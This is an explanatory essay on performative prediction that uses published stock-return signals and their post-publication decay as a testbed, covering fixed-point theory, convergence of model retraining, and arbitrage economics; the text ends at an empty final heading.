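# Financial markets as a testbed for predictors that change what they predict

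## What does it mean for a prediction to change its target?

Some predictions change the events they describe because people act on them. A widely read economic forecast can change how much firms invest, and a report that a road is clear can fill it with cars. Economists have worried about this effect since the 1920s, and machine-learning researchers have studied it since 2020 under the name *performative prediction*. The best-documented cases come from financial markets, where researchers publish forecasts of stock returns on known dates, investors trade on the forecasts, and the result shows up in prices.

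The shares of small companies are a good first case. *The Relationship Between Return and Market Value of Common Stocks* (Banz, 1981) showed that small firms on the New York Stock Exchange had earned higher returns than large ones, even after adjusting for risk. An investor who bought the smallest firms and bet against the largest would have made an average of 1.52 percent a month from 1931 to 1975. Dimensional Fund Advisors opened in the year the paper appeared, and its small-company fund followed Banz's strategy closely. *Anomalies and Market Efficiency* (Schwert, 2002) examined that fund's record from 1982 to 2002. The fund beat the return predicted from its market exposure by 0.2 percent a month, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. (The comparison is rough, since the fund held small firms without betting against large ones.) *Rediscovering Size Effect* (Swedroe) puts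 the American premium on small stocks at an average of 0.9 percent a year from 1982 through 2017, and at zero once the yearly returns are compounded.

Readers could have caused this by bidding up prices. Suppose a small company's share sells for $100 today and will be worth $110 in a year, so a buyer earns 10 percent. If readers of the paper bid the price up to $105, existing owners gain $5 a share, and new buyers earn less than 5 percent.

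Schwert asks whether traders removed a real profit in small stocks or whether the profit was a statistical accident all along. Banz's own figures give some support to the second explanation. Most of the strategy's gain came between 1931 and 1945, and it lost money from 1946 to 1955, decades before Banz published his results.

A weather forecast may change who carries an umbrella, but it doesn't change the weather. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) contrasted Halley's comet, which follows the same orbit whatever astronomers predict, with an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumor of insolvency spreads and depositors line up to withdraw their money. No bank can turn all its loans into cash in a day, so the withdrawals ruin it. Merton reserved the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that starts out false and becomes true through the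 behavior it provokes. In a footnote, he called the opposite case, where the reaction stops the prediction from coming true, the "suicidal prophecy."

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) adds a further condition: at least some of the people involved must mistakenly think that their belief merely reflected a fact. Depositors, for example, believe they escaped a failing bank, when their withdrawals caused it to fail. That condition is too strict for markets, where traders know that buying pushes prices up, so looser definitions work better. A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if it becomes more accurate because people act on it, and *self-defeating* if it becomes less accurate because they do. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes a click more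 likely. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a route attracts drivers to it, which makes the traffic heavier.

The same forecast can be self-fulfilling at first and self-defeating later. While readers of a forecast that favors small stocks are still buying them, the price rises and the forecast looks better, but later returns disappoint. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff considered whether new money might lift returns for a while in strategies based on slow-changing traits, such as a company's accounting value relative to its market price. They found some evidence that these strategies weakened less after publication, but the difference was not statistically significant.

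### The finance behind a trading signal

A *return* is what an investment gains over a period, as a fraction of its starting price. A share that costs $100, pays a $2 dividend and sells for $108 a year later has returned 10 percent. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) reports that American shares returned 9.8 percent a year from 1900 through 2025. Treasury bills, short-term government debt usually treated as riskless, returned 3.4 percent.

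A *signal* is a measurable trait of a stock or other asset that has predicted its later return, as market value did in Banz's data. To measure a signal's strength, researchers build a *long-short portfolio*. They rank all stocks by the signal, buy the top fifth and sell short the bottom fifth, which means borrowing those shares, selling them and buying them back later. If the purchased stocks gain 3 percent in a month and the shorted ones gain 1 percent, the portfolio earns 2 percent. If every stock rises by the same percentage, the portfolio earns nothing.

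Returns from the years a researcher searched are *in-sample*, and returns from any other years are *out-of-sample*. Banz's data stopped in 1975 and his paper came out in 1981, so the years 1976 to 1980 are out-of-sample but before publication. That gap averages 56 months across the 97 signals McLean and Pontiff studied. Returns in this gap help expose *data mining*, the practice of searching many candidate signals and keeping those that worked in past data. If a researcher tests 100 worthless signals at the usual 5 percent threshold, about five will pass by luck. Their apparent returns will vanish as soon as the sample ends, even if no one trades on them. A signal's *decay* is the percentage by which its return falls after the sample ends, whatever the cause, so a drop from 1 percent a month to 0.4 percent is a decay of 60 percent.

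In textbooks, *arbitrage* means making a riskless profit from two inconsistent prices, but writers on trading signals use the word for any trade against a mispricing. If a share worth $50 sells for $48, arbitrageurs buy it until the remaining gap, perhaps 50 cents, no longer covers their costs and risk. Their buying has *price impact*, the change in a price that a trader's own orders cause. An order that begins filling at $20.00 and leaves the price at $20.10 has an impact of half a percent. Impact tends to grow with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) cites this pattern from research on trading costs.

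*Crowding* occurs when many traders hold similar positions because they use similar signals or models. Twenty funds with $50 million each in the same stocks have the same combined exposure as one fund with $1 billion, though the individual funds may not realize it. If one of them has to sell quickly, it pushes prices down and the other nineteen take losses.

Finally, the *Sharpe ratio* compares reward with risk. It is the average return above the riskless rate divided by volatility, the standard deviation of the returns. Banz reports monthly figures for a broad index of American shares from 1926 to 1975: an average return of 0.85 percent, a riskless rate of 0.26 percent and a volatility of 5.88 percent. These give

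$$\frac{0.85 - 0.26}{5.88} \approx 0.10$$

per month. Over a year the average return grows twelvefold but volatility only by the square root of twelve (if months are independent), so the annual ratio is about 0.35. A signal whose excess return halves while its volatility stays put loses half its Sharpe ratio.

### How a forecast reaches its target

A forecast affects a market outcome most directly through other people's trades. A predictor (any person, model or institution that issues forecasts) expects a stock to do well, someone places an order based on the forecast, and the order moves the price. Schmitt points out that the new price then enters the data on which the next model trains. Trading on a forecast can make it more or less accurate. When investors buy what a signal recommends, they use up the return it predicted. By contrast, *Performative Market Making* (Kleitsikas, Leonardos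 and Ventre, 2025) analyzes dealers who quote buying and selling prices, and shows mathematically that when dealers rely on a prevailing model, prices come to fit that model more closely.

A price or a score can also change the firm or person it judges. A company with a high share price can often borrow more cheaply and put up more valuable collateral, which improves the business. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) represents this with a term β(*p* − *v*), where *p* is the market price, *v* is the underlying value and β is the strength of the feedback. If β is 0.1 and a share trades $10 above its value, the value rises by $1 in the next period, which partly justifies the higher price. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives an example from lending, in which a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest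 rate, and the extra burden brings on the default. People can also change the traits by which a model judges them. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates symptoms because the hospital gives extra care to anyone its model rates as high-risk.

A predictor's reward can also give it a reason to change the outcome. An analyst who earns a bonus for accuracy can study a company harder or, with control of enough money, forecast a closing price of $50 and buy until the stock closes at $50. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of lowering prediction error *learning* and *steering*. Steering differs from an ordinary market reaction because the predictor gains from the change in the outcome. Investors who bought small stocks after reading Banz did not improve the accuracy of his forecast and may well have reduced it.

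These paths leave different evidence. *Publication Effect* (Ivković and Zekhnini, 2026) followed 34 signals built from company accounts, using data from 1994 to 2022. Before a signal was published, prices drifted for a long time after a company's disclosure. After publication, prices moved within days of a disclosure, and less of the drift was left for later buyers. Yet on average the signals were as closely related to companies' later earnings as before. This is what we would expect if investors had changed their trading and the businesses had carried on as usual.

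### Markets as a testbed

The main advantage of financial markets as a testbed is that the relevant events have known dates. Academic journals have published hundreds of signals, and each issue shows its month of publication, so a researcher can split a signal's history into before and after. McLean and Pontiff did this for their 97 signals and found that the average return was lower after publication. Their findings were the same when they counted from a paper's first appearance online, where that came earlier. Prices are available for every trading day and company filings carry exact dates, so Ivković and Zekhnini could measure reactions over a three-day window.

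Readers of these papers also have an unusually good reason to act, because the forecasts are about money, and their actions are recorded. McLean and Pontiff found that after a signal was published, trading volume rose in the stocks it selects, and short sellers focused more on the stocks it ranks lowest. Some investors announce which research they use. In 1993, Dimensional added to its small-company fund a second fund for small firms that were cheap relative to their accounting value, a trait that academic work had just made famous. According to Schwert, the extra return that had motivated this fund also failed to appear in the following years.

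In markets, a prediction can also be tested on data from before it was published. Schwert describes how three economists collected accounting data from 1929 through 1963 to check the premium on cheap stocks, which previous studies had measured in later years. They found a similar premium in the older data. The papers of the 1990s could not have influenced investors in that period, so this is decent evidence that the premium was more than a chance finding.

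However, Wiggins (2016), in a digest of McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* that shares its title, objects that the publication date only approximates when traders learn of a pattern. For example, it is hard to say when momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, was discovered, because two economists described elements of it in 1937 and a well-known paper on a form of it appeared in 2012.

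Traders make money by correcting errors. Anyone who spots an underpriced share can profit by buying it, and the purchase reduces the error. Forecasts in markets therefore tend to be self-defeating, perhaps much more than forecasts in other settings. When a teacher wrongly thinks a student is mediocre, there is no comparable group of traders who can profit by correcting the mistake. This pressure applies only where there is an error to correct. If small stocks return more because they are riskier, investors who learn of the higher return have no reason to change their holdings, so it should persist.

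Markets also lack a good comparison case. Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling belief is to ask what would have happened had people believed something else. Medical researchers can come close to answering this by randomly giving some patients an inert injection they believe is a painkiller and giving others nothing. Nobody can observe how the New York Stock Exchange would have behaved had Banz never published. Ordinary historical data don't provide the answer either. Schmitt proves, for a simple linear model, that if no one acted on a forecast during the recorded years, every possible strength of feedback fits the data equally well. Foreign markets offer a partial comparison, and Ivković and Zekhnini note that many signals have persisted abroad. But investors abroad can read the same journals, and their markets differ from the American one in many other ways.

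## Can a public forecast come true once people react to it?

In the 1920s, American forecasting services sold charts meant to show where business was heading, and the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern studied them during a stay at Harvard. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), Morgenstern (1928) argued that such forecasting could not succeed. If a respected institute announces that wheat will be expensive next year, farmers plant more of it, the harvest is large, and wheat turns out cheap. The institute could foresee this and announce a low price instead, but then farmers would plant less and the price would be high. Each correction sets off another reaction. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes's duel with Professor Moriarty, in which each man's best move depends on what he thinks the other expects.

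In 1935 he turned the same argument against economic theories in which everyone foresees the future perfectly. In passages that appear in English in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025), he observed that a person with perfect foresight would need to know how his own actions and everyone else's affect prices, and how his future behavior will influence other people's. He called the assumption completely nonsensical.

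### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, found a gap in Morgenstern's argument, and so did Herbert Simon in a paper on election polls the same year. People may react to every forecast without falsifying every one, because there could be a number that, once announced, leads them to act in a way that makes it correct.

Grunberg and Modigliani called a forecast *private* if it has no influence on events and *public* if it can change them. If *F* is a public forecast and *R*(*F*) is the outcome after people react to it, the forecast is correct when *R*(*F*) = *F*. Such a forecast is called a *fixed point* of *R*. A fixed point must exist if the outcome stays within limits, as a vote share stays between 0 and 100 percent, and *R* is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

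Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a pencil and a square. The forecast runs along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1, and the two are equal on the diagonal. The curve of *R* starts on the left edge, which lies on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, which lies on or below it. If the pencil stays on the paper and inside the square, the curve must touch the diagonal, and the forecast at that point comes true.

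For a worked case, suppose that next year's wheat price in dollars is

$$\text{outcome} = 10 + b \times \text{forecast}$$

where *b* is negative because a high forecast leads farmers to plant more. Setting the outcome equal to the forecast gives 10/(1 − *b*). If *b* is −0.5, the correct forecast is 10/1.5, or $6.67. A forecaster who doesn't know the formula can still find it by trial. A forecast of 0 leads to a price of 10, a forecast of 10 leads to 5, and the next prices are 7.5 and 6.25. Each miss is half the size of the last one and in the opposite direction, so the forecasts settle at 6.67.

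If *b* is −1.2, a correct forecast still exists at 10/2.2, or about $4.55, but trial and error leads away from it. A forecaster who starts nearby, at $4, sees prices of $5.20, $3.76, $5.49 and $3.41, and each miss is 20 percent larger than the one before. Since the price can't fall below zero, the forecasts end up alternating between $0 and $10 forever.

Morgenstern was right about that forecaster. The philosopher Roger Buck later argued that correct public forecasts are possible if the successive corrections converge, because the forecaster then catches up with the public. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this was a tempting misreading of their theorem, which doesn't depend on convergence. A forecaster who knows how farmers respond can solve the equation and announce $4.55 the first time.

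Whether a forecast can come true also depends on the limits on the outcome. A positive *b* might describe an asset that people buy more of when the forecast is high. If *b* is exactly 1, the price always ends up $10 above the forecast, so no forecast can be correct. But if buyers can't pay more than $100, a forecast of $100 comes true.

A published trading signal could have a fixed point of the same kind. Suppose small stocks would earn an extra 6 percent a year if nobody acted on the forecast, and every percentage point of forecast return attracts enough buying to remove half a point. A published forecast of 6 percent fails, because only 3 percent is left, but a forecast of 4 percent comes true. A signal can therefore weaken after publication and still support an accurate forecast. (The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that some reward for research has to survive,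 or nobody would pay to do it.)

### What the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are those of private prediction. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) thinks this understates the problem. To find the correct forecast, the forecaster must know *R*, which requires knowing both how the whole market works and how far people will believe the announcement. In the wheat example with *b* = −0.5, suppose farmers give the forecast only half the expected weight, so *b* is really −0.25. The announced $6.67 then produces a price of $8.33, and the correct forecast would have been $8.

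What a forecaster needs for a public forecast to come true depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera's model contains "hermits," who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding crowded roads, and "trackers," who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, the group settles at a single stable level. A forecaster who can work out that level privately can also announce it correctly, even without knowing how many people will believe it. If nearly everyone is a tracker, the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge, because a forecast that everyone believes comes true even if it would have been wrong as a private forecast.

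Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a more basic obstacle. When people trade under uncertainty, there may be no public forecast that would be statistically correct if they believed it, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. This can happen even in an otherwise well-behaved economy. The standard is higher than in the wheat example, where one number has to match one price. A statistical forecast has to be right across all the situations the data might describe, and traders can learn something about those data from the forecast itself. Jordan's result doesn't establish how many real markets have this problem.

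Another objection concerned Simon's use of continuity. The cosmologist John Barrow argued that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, on which Simon's proof relies, can't be applied to discrete choices such as voting for one candidate or another. The economist Steven Durlauf replied that this objection "completely misses the point." Philosophical critics also argued that pure mathematics can't establish what is possible in society, and that the proof was unnecessary because some published election forecasts had come true. Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

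The objection holds for very small groups. If one person always does the opposite of what you predict, you can't announce a correct prediction. But in an electorate of a million, one switched vote changes a candidate's share by only 0.0001 percentage points. As long as no two voters switch at the same forecast, some forecast will be correct to within one vote. Discreteness is a serious problem only when many people switch at the same forecast.

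### Models that retrain on their own effects

Engineers who run predictive models face a version of Morgenstern's regress. When a model's forecasts change people's behavior, the data it learned from go out of date, and the usual remedy is to retrain it on new data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this process settles down, in the paper that founded the study of performative prediction. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner were two of its four authors.)

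A model has adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, written θ. The *distribution map* 𝒟(θ) gives the data that appear once people are living with the model θ. For a bank, it would describe the applicants and defaults that follow after the bank starts setting interest rates with that model. Risk(θ, 𝒟) is the model's average error on the data 𝒟, and its *performative risk* is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

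$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$$

A model is *performatively stable* if no other choice of θ would better fit the data produced by the model's use, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data these models produce never give anyone a reason to change them. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. An engineer can test stability with data from the model in use, but confirming optimality would require knowing what data every other model would have produced.

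Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here the *sensitivity* ε is the most the data can shift when θ changes by 1. The shift is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The *strong convexity* γ is the minimum curvature of the error as θ varies, so when γ is high, the error rises quickly as θ moves away from its best value. The *smoothness* β limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the error curve.

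Suppose a retraining changes θ by *d*. The data then shift by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope of the error curve by at most βε*d*. Because that slope increases at a rate of at least γ, the curve's lowest point moves by at most (εβ/γ)*d*. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each retraining changes the model less than the previous one did, and the process converges. For the wheat price, with error measured as the squared miss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of *b*. The forecasts therefore converge if *b* is between −1 and 1, which is why they converged when *b* was −0.5 but not when it was −1.2.

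Some models that break the condition still converge, but convergence is no longer guaranteed. Traders' models may well break it. Price impact follows a square-root pattern, so even a small first order moves the price disproportionately. If a trader's orders grow in proportion to the forecast, no finite ε bounds the price response for forecasts close to zero. The response there is steep but still continuous, so a correct forecast can exist even if retraining never reaches it.

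### The biased coin

In the wheat example, the stable forecast is also optimal because it has no error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the economists of the 1950s assumed a perfect private forecast was possible, whereas machine-learning researchers generally don't. When some uncertainty remains, the stable forecast and the optimal forecast can differ.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Each coin has a visible mark *X*, which is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θ*X*, and the true probability is

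$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$$

where μ is the effect of the mark itself and ε is the strength of the feedback from the forecast. Let μ be 0.1 and ε be 0.3. If the model ignores the mark (θ = 0), coins marked +1 land heads 60 percent of the time. An engineer who fits the model to those data gets θ = 0.1 and forecasts 60 percent, but the forecast itself raises the true rate to 63 percent. Retraining gives 0.13, then 0.139, and eventually the stable value μ/(1 − ε), or 0.143. The forecast and the true rate are then both 64.3 percent.

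The performative risk, again using squared error, works out to

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{4} - 2\mu\theta + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25.

| Model | θ | Forecast for a +1 coin | True rate of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before its use | 0.100 | 60.0% | 63.0% | 0.234 |
| Performatively stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
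| Performatively optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though its forecast is 7.5 percentage points too high. Part of any forecaster's error comes from the randomness of the coin, and a coin that lands heads 67.5 percent of the time is easier to predict than one that lands heads 64.3 percent of the time. The exaggerated forecast lowers this part of the error from 0.230 to 0.219, while the exaggeration adds only 0.006. A predictor judged only on its error would therefore score better by overstating its forecasts.

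An engineer who kept retraining would undo this improvement. Retraining on the data the optimal model produces gives θ = 0.175, retraining again gives 0.1525, and further rounds move θ back toward 0.143.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the distance between the stable model and the optimal one is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* limits how fast the error changes with the data. For the coin, *L* is 1 and the bound is 0.3, while the actual distance is 0.107.

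### Responses that jump

Some responses to a forecast are discontinuous. Many schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the forecast can make a large difference to the student. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) constructs a case in which no single forecast is correct. An event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point below it otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by one point.

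Perdomo solves this by randomizing the forecast. If the forecaster announces 50 percent half the time and very slightly more than 50 percent the rest of the time, the errors cancel and the forecasts are right on average. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always learn such forecasts from repeated attempts, without knowing *R* or assuming that it is continuous. The proof requires only that the outcomes stay within limits and that the forecasts don't change the features used to make them.

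One suitable algorithm, from 2005, adds up the past errors before each forecast, giving more weight to cases similar to the current one and to forecasts close to the number it is considering. If past forecasts near 60 percent were mostly too low, 60 percent is probably too low again. The algorithm searches for a number at which the weighted errors cancel out. After *n* rounds, the forecaster has *n* forecasting rules and chooses one of them at random for each new case. The remaining average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

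This answers much of Palacio-Vera's objection, since the forecaster no longer has to know in advance how people will respond. But the proof assumes people keep responding in the same way, which is doubtful for traders who learn from their losses.

Forecasts that are right on average can also be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, the randomized forecasts have an average squared error of about 0.25, as large as that of the worst fixed forecast. Always forecasting zero would make the event happen only 1 percent of the time, for an error of 0.01.

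Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* applies a related method to games in which all players use the same public prediction to choose their actions. The predictions are often close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Predicting a Nash equilibrium can be a fixed point because players who believe the prediction have no reason to deviate from it.

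Researchers have also relaxed the 2020 paper's assumption that the data depend only on the model now in use. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe later work in which the next data depend on both the current model and the current data. This can represent a loan applicant who improves her finances a little each year as she learns what the bank rewards.

The original theory also allows people to react to a model's exact parameters, which outsiders rarely see. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that the data depend only on the model's predictions. Under this assumption, the convergence result extends to neural networks, whose error usually isn't convex in their parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list further extensions, including several predictors that retrain at the same time and a public that loses trust after inaccurate forecasts.

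Other researchers assume that a forecast affects only the outcome of the person it concerns. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this assumption fails even in the school example if money is limited, because help for one student leaves less for another. It seems to fit stocks even less well, since an investor who buys one company's shares often sells another's to pay for them.

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. To collect one, researchers would have to deploy many models and measure how people responded to each, which could be expensive or unethical. Experimenters have instead used invented data, or real data with invented reactions. The history of published trading signals does contain real reactions, although each signal was published only once.

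## How much do trading signals weaken once they are known?

Markets have to leave some reward for research, and Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, used a model of two assets to study how much of what researchers learn ends up in prices. One asset is safe, and the other has the return

$$u = \theta + \varepsilon$$

Traders can pay *c* to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay can still learn something about θ from the price, because informed traders bid it up when θ is high. But the price doesn't let them work out θ exactly, since the supply of the asset also varies at random and a shortage raises the price too.

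As more traders pay for θ, everyone else can learn more from the price, so the advantage of paying shrinks. The number of informed traders settles where paying and not paying are equally attractive. The squared correlation between the price and θ is then

$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{e^{2ac} - 1}{n}$$

where *a* measures how much traders dislike risk and *n* is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If *n* is 1 and *ac* is 0.05, the squared correlation is 0.89. If the information costs four times as much, it falls to 0.51.

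The amount of randomness in the supply doesn't appear in this formula. More randomness makes θ harder to infer from the price, but this leads more traders to pay to learn θ, and their trades exactly offset the extra noise. Some randomness is still essential, because without any, the price would reveal θ completely and nobody would pay. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and the first trader to pay would profit.

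In this model, publishing a signal lowers *c* because investors no longer have to search decades of data to find it. More of them then trade on the signal, which reduces the profit. They still have to buy data and pay to trade, so some of the return should remain.

### How much money a signal can absorb

Suppose a signal's long-short portfolio earns 0.58 percent a month, each $1 billion traded on the signal lowers that return by 0.10 percentage points, and trading costs 0.20 percent a month. (Only the 0.58 comes from real data. It is the average McLean and Pontiff found for their 97 signals in the years the original studies covered.) If traders invest *q* billion dollars, each dollar earns

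$$0.58 - 0.10q - 0.20$$

percent a month after costs.

A fund that is alone in trading on the signal earns the most by investing $1.9 billion. At that size, the signal returns 0.39 percent a month, and the fund keeps 0.19 percent after costs, or about $3.6 million. Investing another $1 billion would earn about $0.9 million a month but reduce the monthly profit on the money already invested by $1.9 million.

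A rival has no reason to care about the first fund's return, so if anyone can enter, investors keep adding money until the total reaches $3.8 billion and the remaining 0.20 percent just covers costs.

| Funds using the signal | Total invested | Monthly return left | Decay | Combined monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.9 billion | 0.39% | 33% | $3.6 million |
| 2 | $2.5 billion | 0.33% | 44% | $3.2 million |
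| 10 | $3.5 billion | 0.23% | 60% | $1.2 million |
| Free entry | $3.8 billion | 0.20% | 66% | $0 |

The rows for two and ten funds assume each fund correctly predicts how much the others will invest. In practice, funds often can't see one another's positions. If two funds each invest $1.9 billion because they believe they are alone, they earn nothing after costs. If three funds do so, the signal returns only 0.01 percent a month, and they lose 0.19 percent a month after costs. Crowding can therefore make a signal unprofitable even before a rush to sell causes sudden losses.

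### Why arbitrageurs stop early

Arbitrageurs face other obstacles besides trading costs. Suppose a fund pays $48 for a share worth $50, and nervous sellers then push the price down to $43. The fund was right about the share's value, but it has lost about 10 percent, and its clients may not be able to tell bad luck from bad judgment. If they withdraw their money, the fund has to sell while the price is low. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analyzed this problem in 1997. The loss is larger if the share is illiquid, because a quick sale then pushes the price down further.

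Funds also limit their stakes because of *idiosyncratic risk*, the risk specific to one company. A fund can protect itself against a general fall in the market by shorting other stocks, but this won't help if one of its companies loses a lawsuit. In a 2006 review, Pontiff concluded that this risk was the largest single cost arbitrageurs face. If traders in the example above required an extra 0.10 percent a month to compensate for risk, they would stop at $2.8 billion and leave a return of 0.30 percent.

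A signal can also weaken without anyone having made a mistake. *Anomaly Discovery and Arbitrage Trading* models consumers who avoid one of two assets because it would add to risks they already face. Their avoidance lowers its price and raises its expected return. Arbitrageurs who don't face those risks can buy the asset once they learn of the pattern. So a higher return that compensates some investors for risk may still shrink after publication, if the new buyers can bear the risk more easily. The paper cites Dimensional Fund Advisors, which built a fund on Banz's findings, as an example of an investor guided by research. The firm managed $378 billion in June 2014.

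### Returns while a signal is dying

A signal's returns can rise temporarily while traders are discovering it. Suppose a group of stocks is 20 percent too cheap, and the gap would normally close evenly over five years. Their owners would earn about 4 percent a year more than other investors. If traders discover the pattern and close the whole gap in the first year, the owners earn the entire 20 percent that year and nothing extra afterward. A researcher whose data stop after the first year would see record returns, even though the signal no longer has any value.

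*Alpha* is the part of a return that a standard model of risk doesn't explain. In *Understanding Alpha Decay*, Pénasse (2022) explains that when a signal's future alpha falls, prices adjust, and the adjustment itself produces a positive return. Researchers may mistake this return for evidence that the signal will last. Using common examples from research on stock returns, Pénasse found a gap of around 1.4 percent a year between measured and true alpha, according to the University of Luxembourg's *Understanding Alpha Decay with Prof. Julien Pénasse* (2022). He proposes a formula to correct for this gap and warns that new and popular products, such as funds that select companies on environmental and social criteria, may have misleadingly high early returns.

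This is a large error for a signal that earns a few percent a year. A study that compares returns before and after publication may also underestimate the eventual decay, because returns during the years of adjustment raise the post-publication average.

### What happened to 97 published signals

McLean and Pontiff collected their 97 signals from 80 studies in finance, accounting and economics journals. They included only signals that were statistically significant at the 5 percent level in the original study and that they could build from public data. They followed each signal's long-short portfolio through three periods, using data up to 2013.

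| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The average returns alone would imply decay of 31 and 55 percent. The figures of 26 and 58 percent come from a regression that compares each signal with its own earlier returns and pools all the months, so signals with long records count for more. McLean and Pontiff rejected both the hypothesis that returns hadn't changed after publication and the hypothesis that they had disappeared. The portfolios they built for 12 of the signals had only weak returns even in the original sample, but excluding those signals changes the decay only slightly, to 28 and 59 percent.

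Signals with higher original returns lost more percentage points after publication. The estimated decline in monthly return was 0.002 percentage points plus 0.548 times the original monthly return, so strong and weak signals alike lost roughly 55 percent of their return. Traders might have caused this pattern by putting more money into the signals with the highest returns. But data mining would have a similar effect, since luck is likely to have inflated the highest original returns the most.

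The 26 percent decline before publication helps separate the effect of data mining from the effect of publication. Chance findings fail as soon as the original sample ends, so the whole effect of data mining should already be visible in this period. Some of the decline may also come from investors who read drafts and traded early, since the papers were available on average about a year before they appeared in print. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26 percent as an upper bound on the effect of data mining and other statistical biases, which makes the remaining 32 percentage points a lower bound on the effect of publication.

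However, this reasoning holds only if early trading lowers returns. If Pénasse is right, investors still bidding up prices before publication would have raised returns, which could hide some of the effect of data mining. The timing of the decline hints at this. In the first 12 months after the original samples ended, returns were almost the same as before, although chance findings should have vanished at once. For the rest of the period before publication, they were more than 0.20 percentage points a month below the in-sample average.

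Returns stayed at about that level for two years after publication and then fell further. The shortfall was 0.41 points in the third year, 0.43 in the fourth and 0.21 in the fifth, and averaged 0.34 points after that. McLean and Pontiff caution that splitting the data this finely leaves little for each estimate, so the pattern may be mostly noise. A delay of a few years would still make sense, because some investors don't read a paper until long after it comes out.

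### Signs of arbitrage

A fall in returns doesn't show who was trading, so McLean and Pontiff looked for other evidence of arbitrage. They first compared signals that are more and less costly to trade on. After publication, returns were lower for signals that mainly select liquid stocks with little idiosyncratic risk, and idiosyncratic risk had the clearest relationship with returns. The theory of limits to arbitrage predicts this pattern. But returns on such signals were generally lower before publication too, so the comparison is better evidence that costs restrain arbitrageurs than that publication attracts them.

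The increases in trading and short selling after publication are more direct evidence. The number of shares traded in the selected stocks rose by about 19 percent and the dollar value traded by about 10 percent, after allowing for the general growth in trading. The fraction of shares sold short was 0.14 percentage points higher for the lowest-ranked stocks than for the highest-ranked ones in the original samples, and 0.46 points higher after publication. About half of the increase in this gap occurred before publication, which supports the idea that some investors learned of the signals early.

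Publication also changed which signals' returns moved together. Before a signal was published, its portfolio tended to gain 0.75 percent when a portfolio of other unpublished signals gained 1 percent, and its returns had no relationship with those of published signals. After publication, it tended to gain less than 0.1 percent when the unpublished signals gained 1 percent, and about 0.64 percent when the published ones did.

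This change is hard to attribute to data mining, because there is no reason for a lucky pattern to start moving with other published signals. Shared owners would explain it well, since funds that trade on many published signals will buy all of these portfolios when clients send money and sell them all when clients withdraw it. If so, an investor who holds ten published signals may have less protection than their separate histories suggest.

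### Newer estimates

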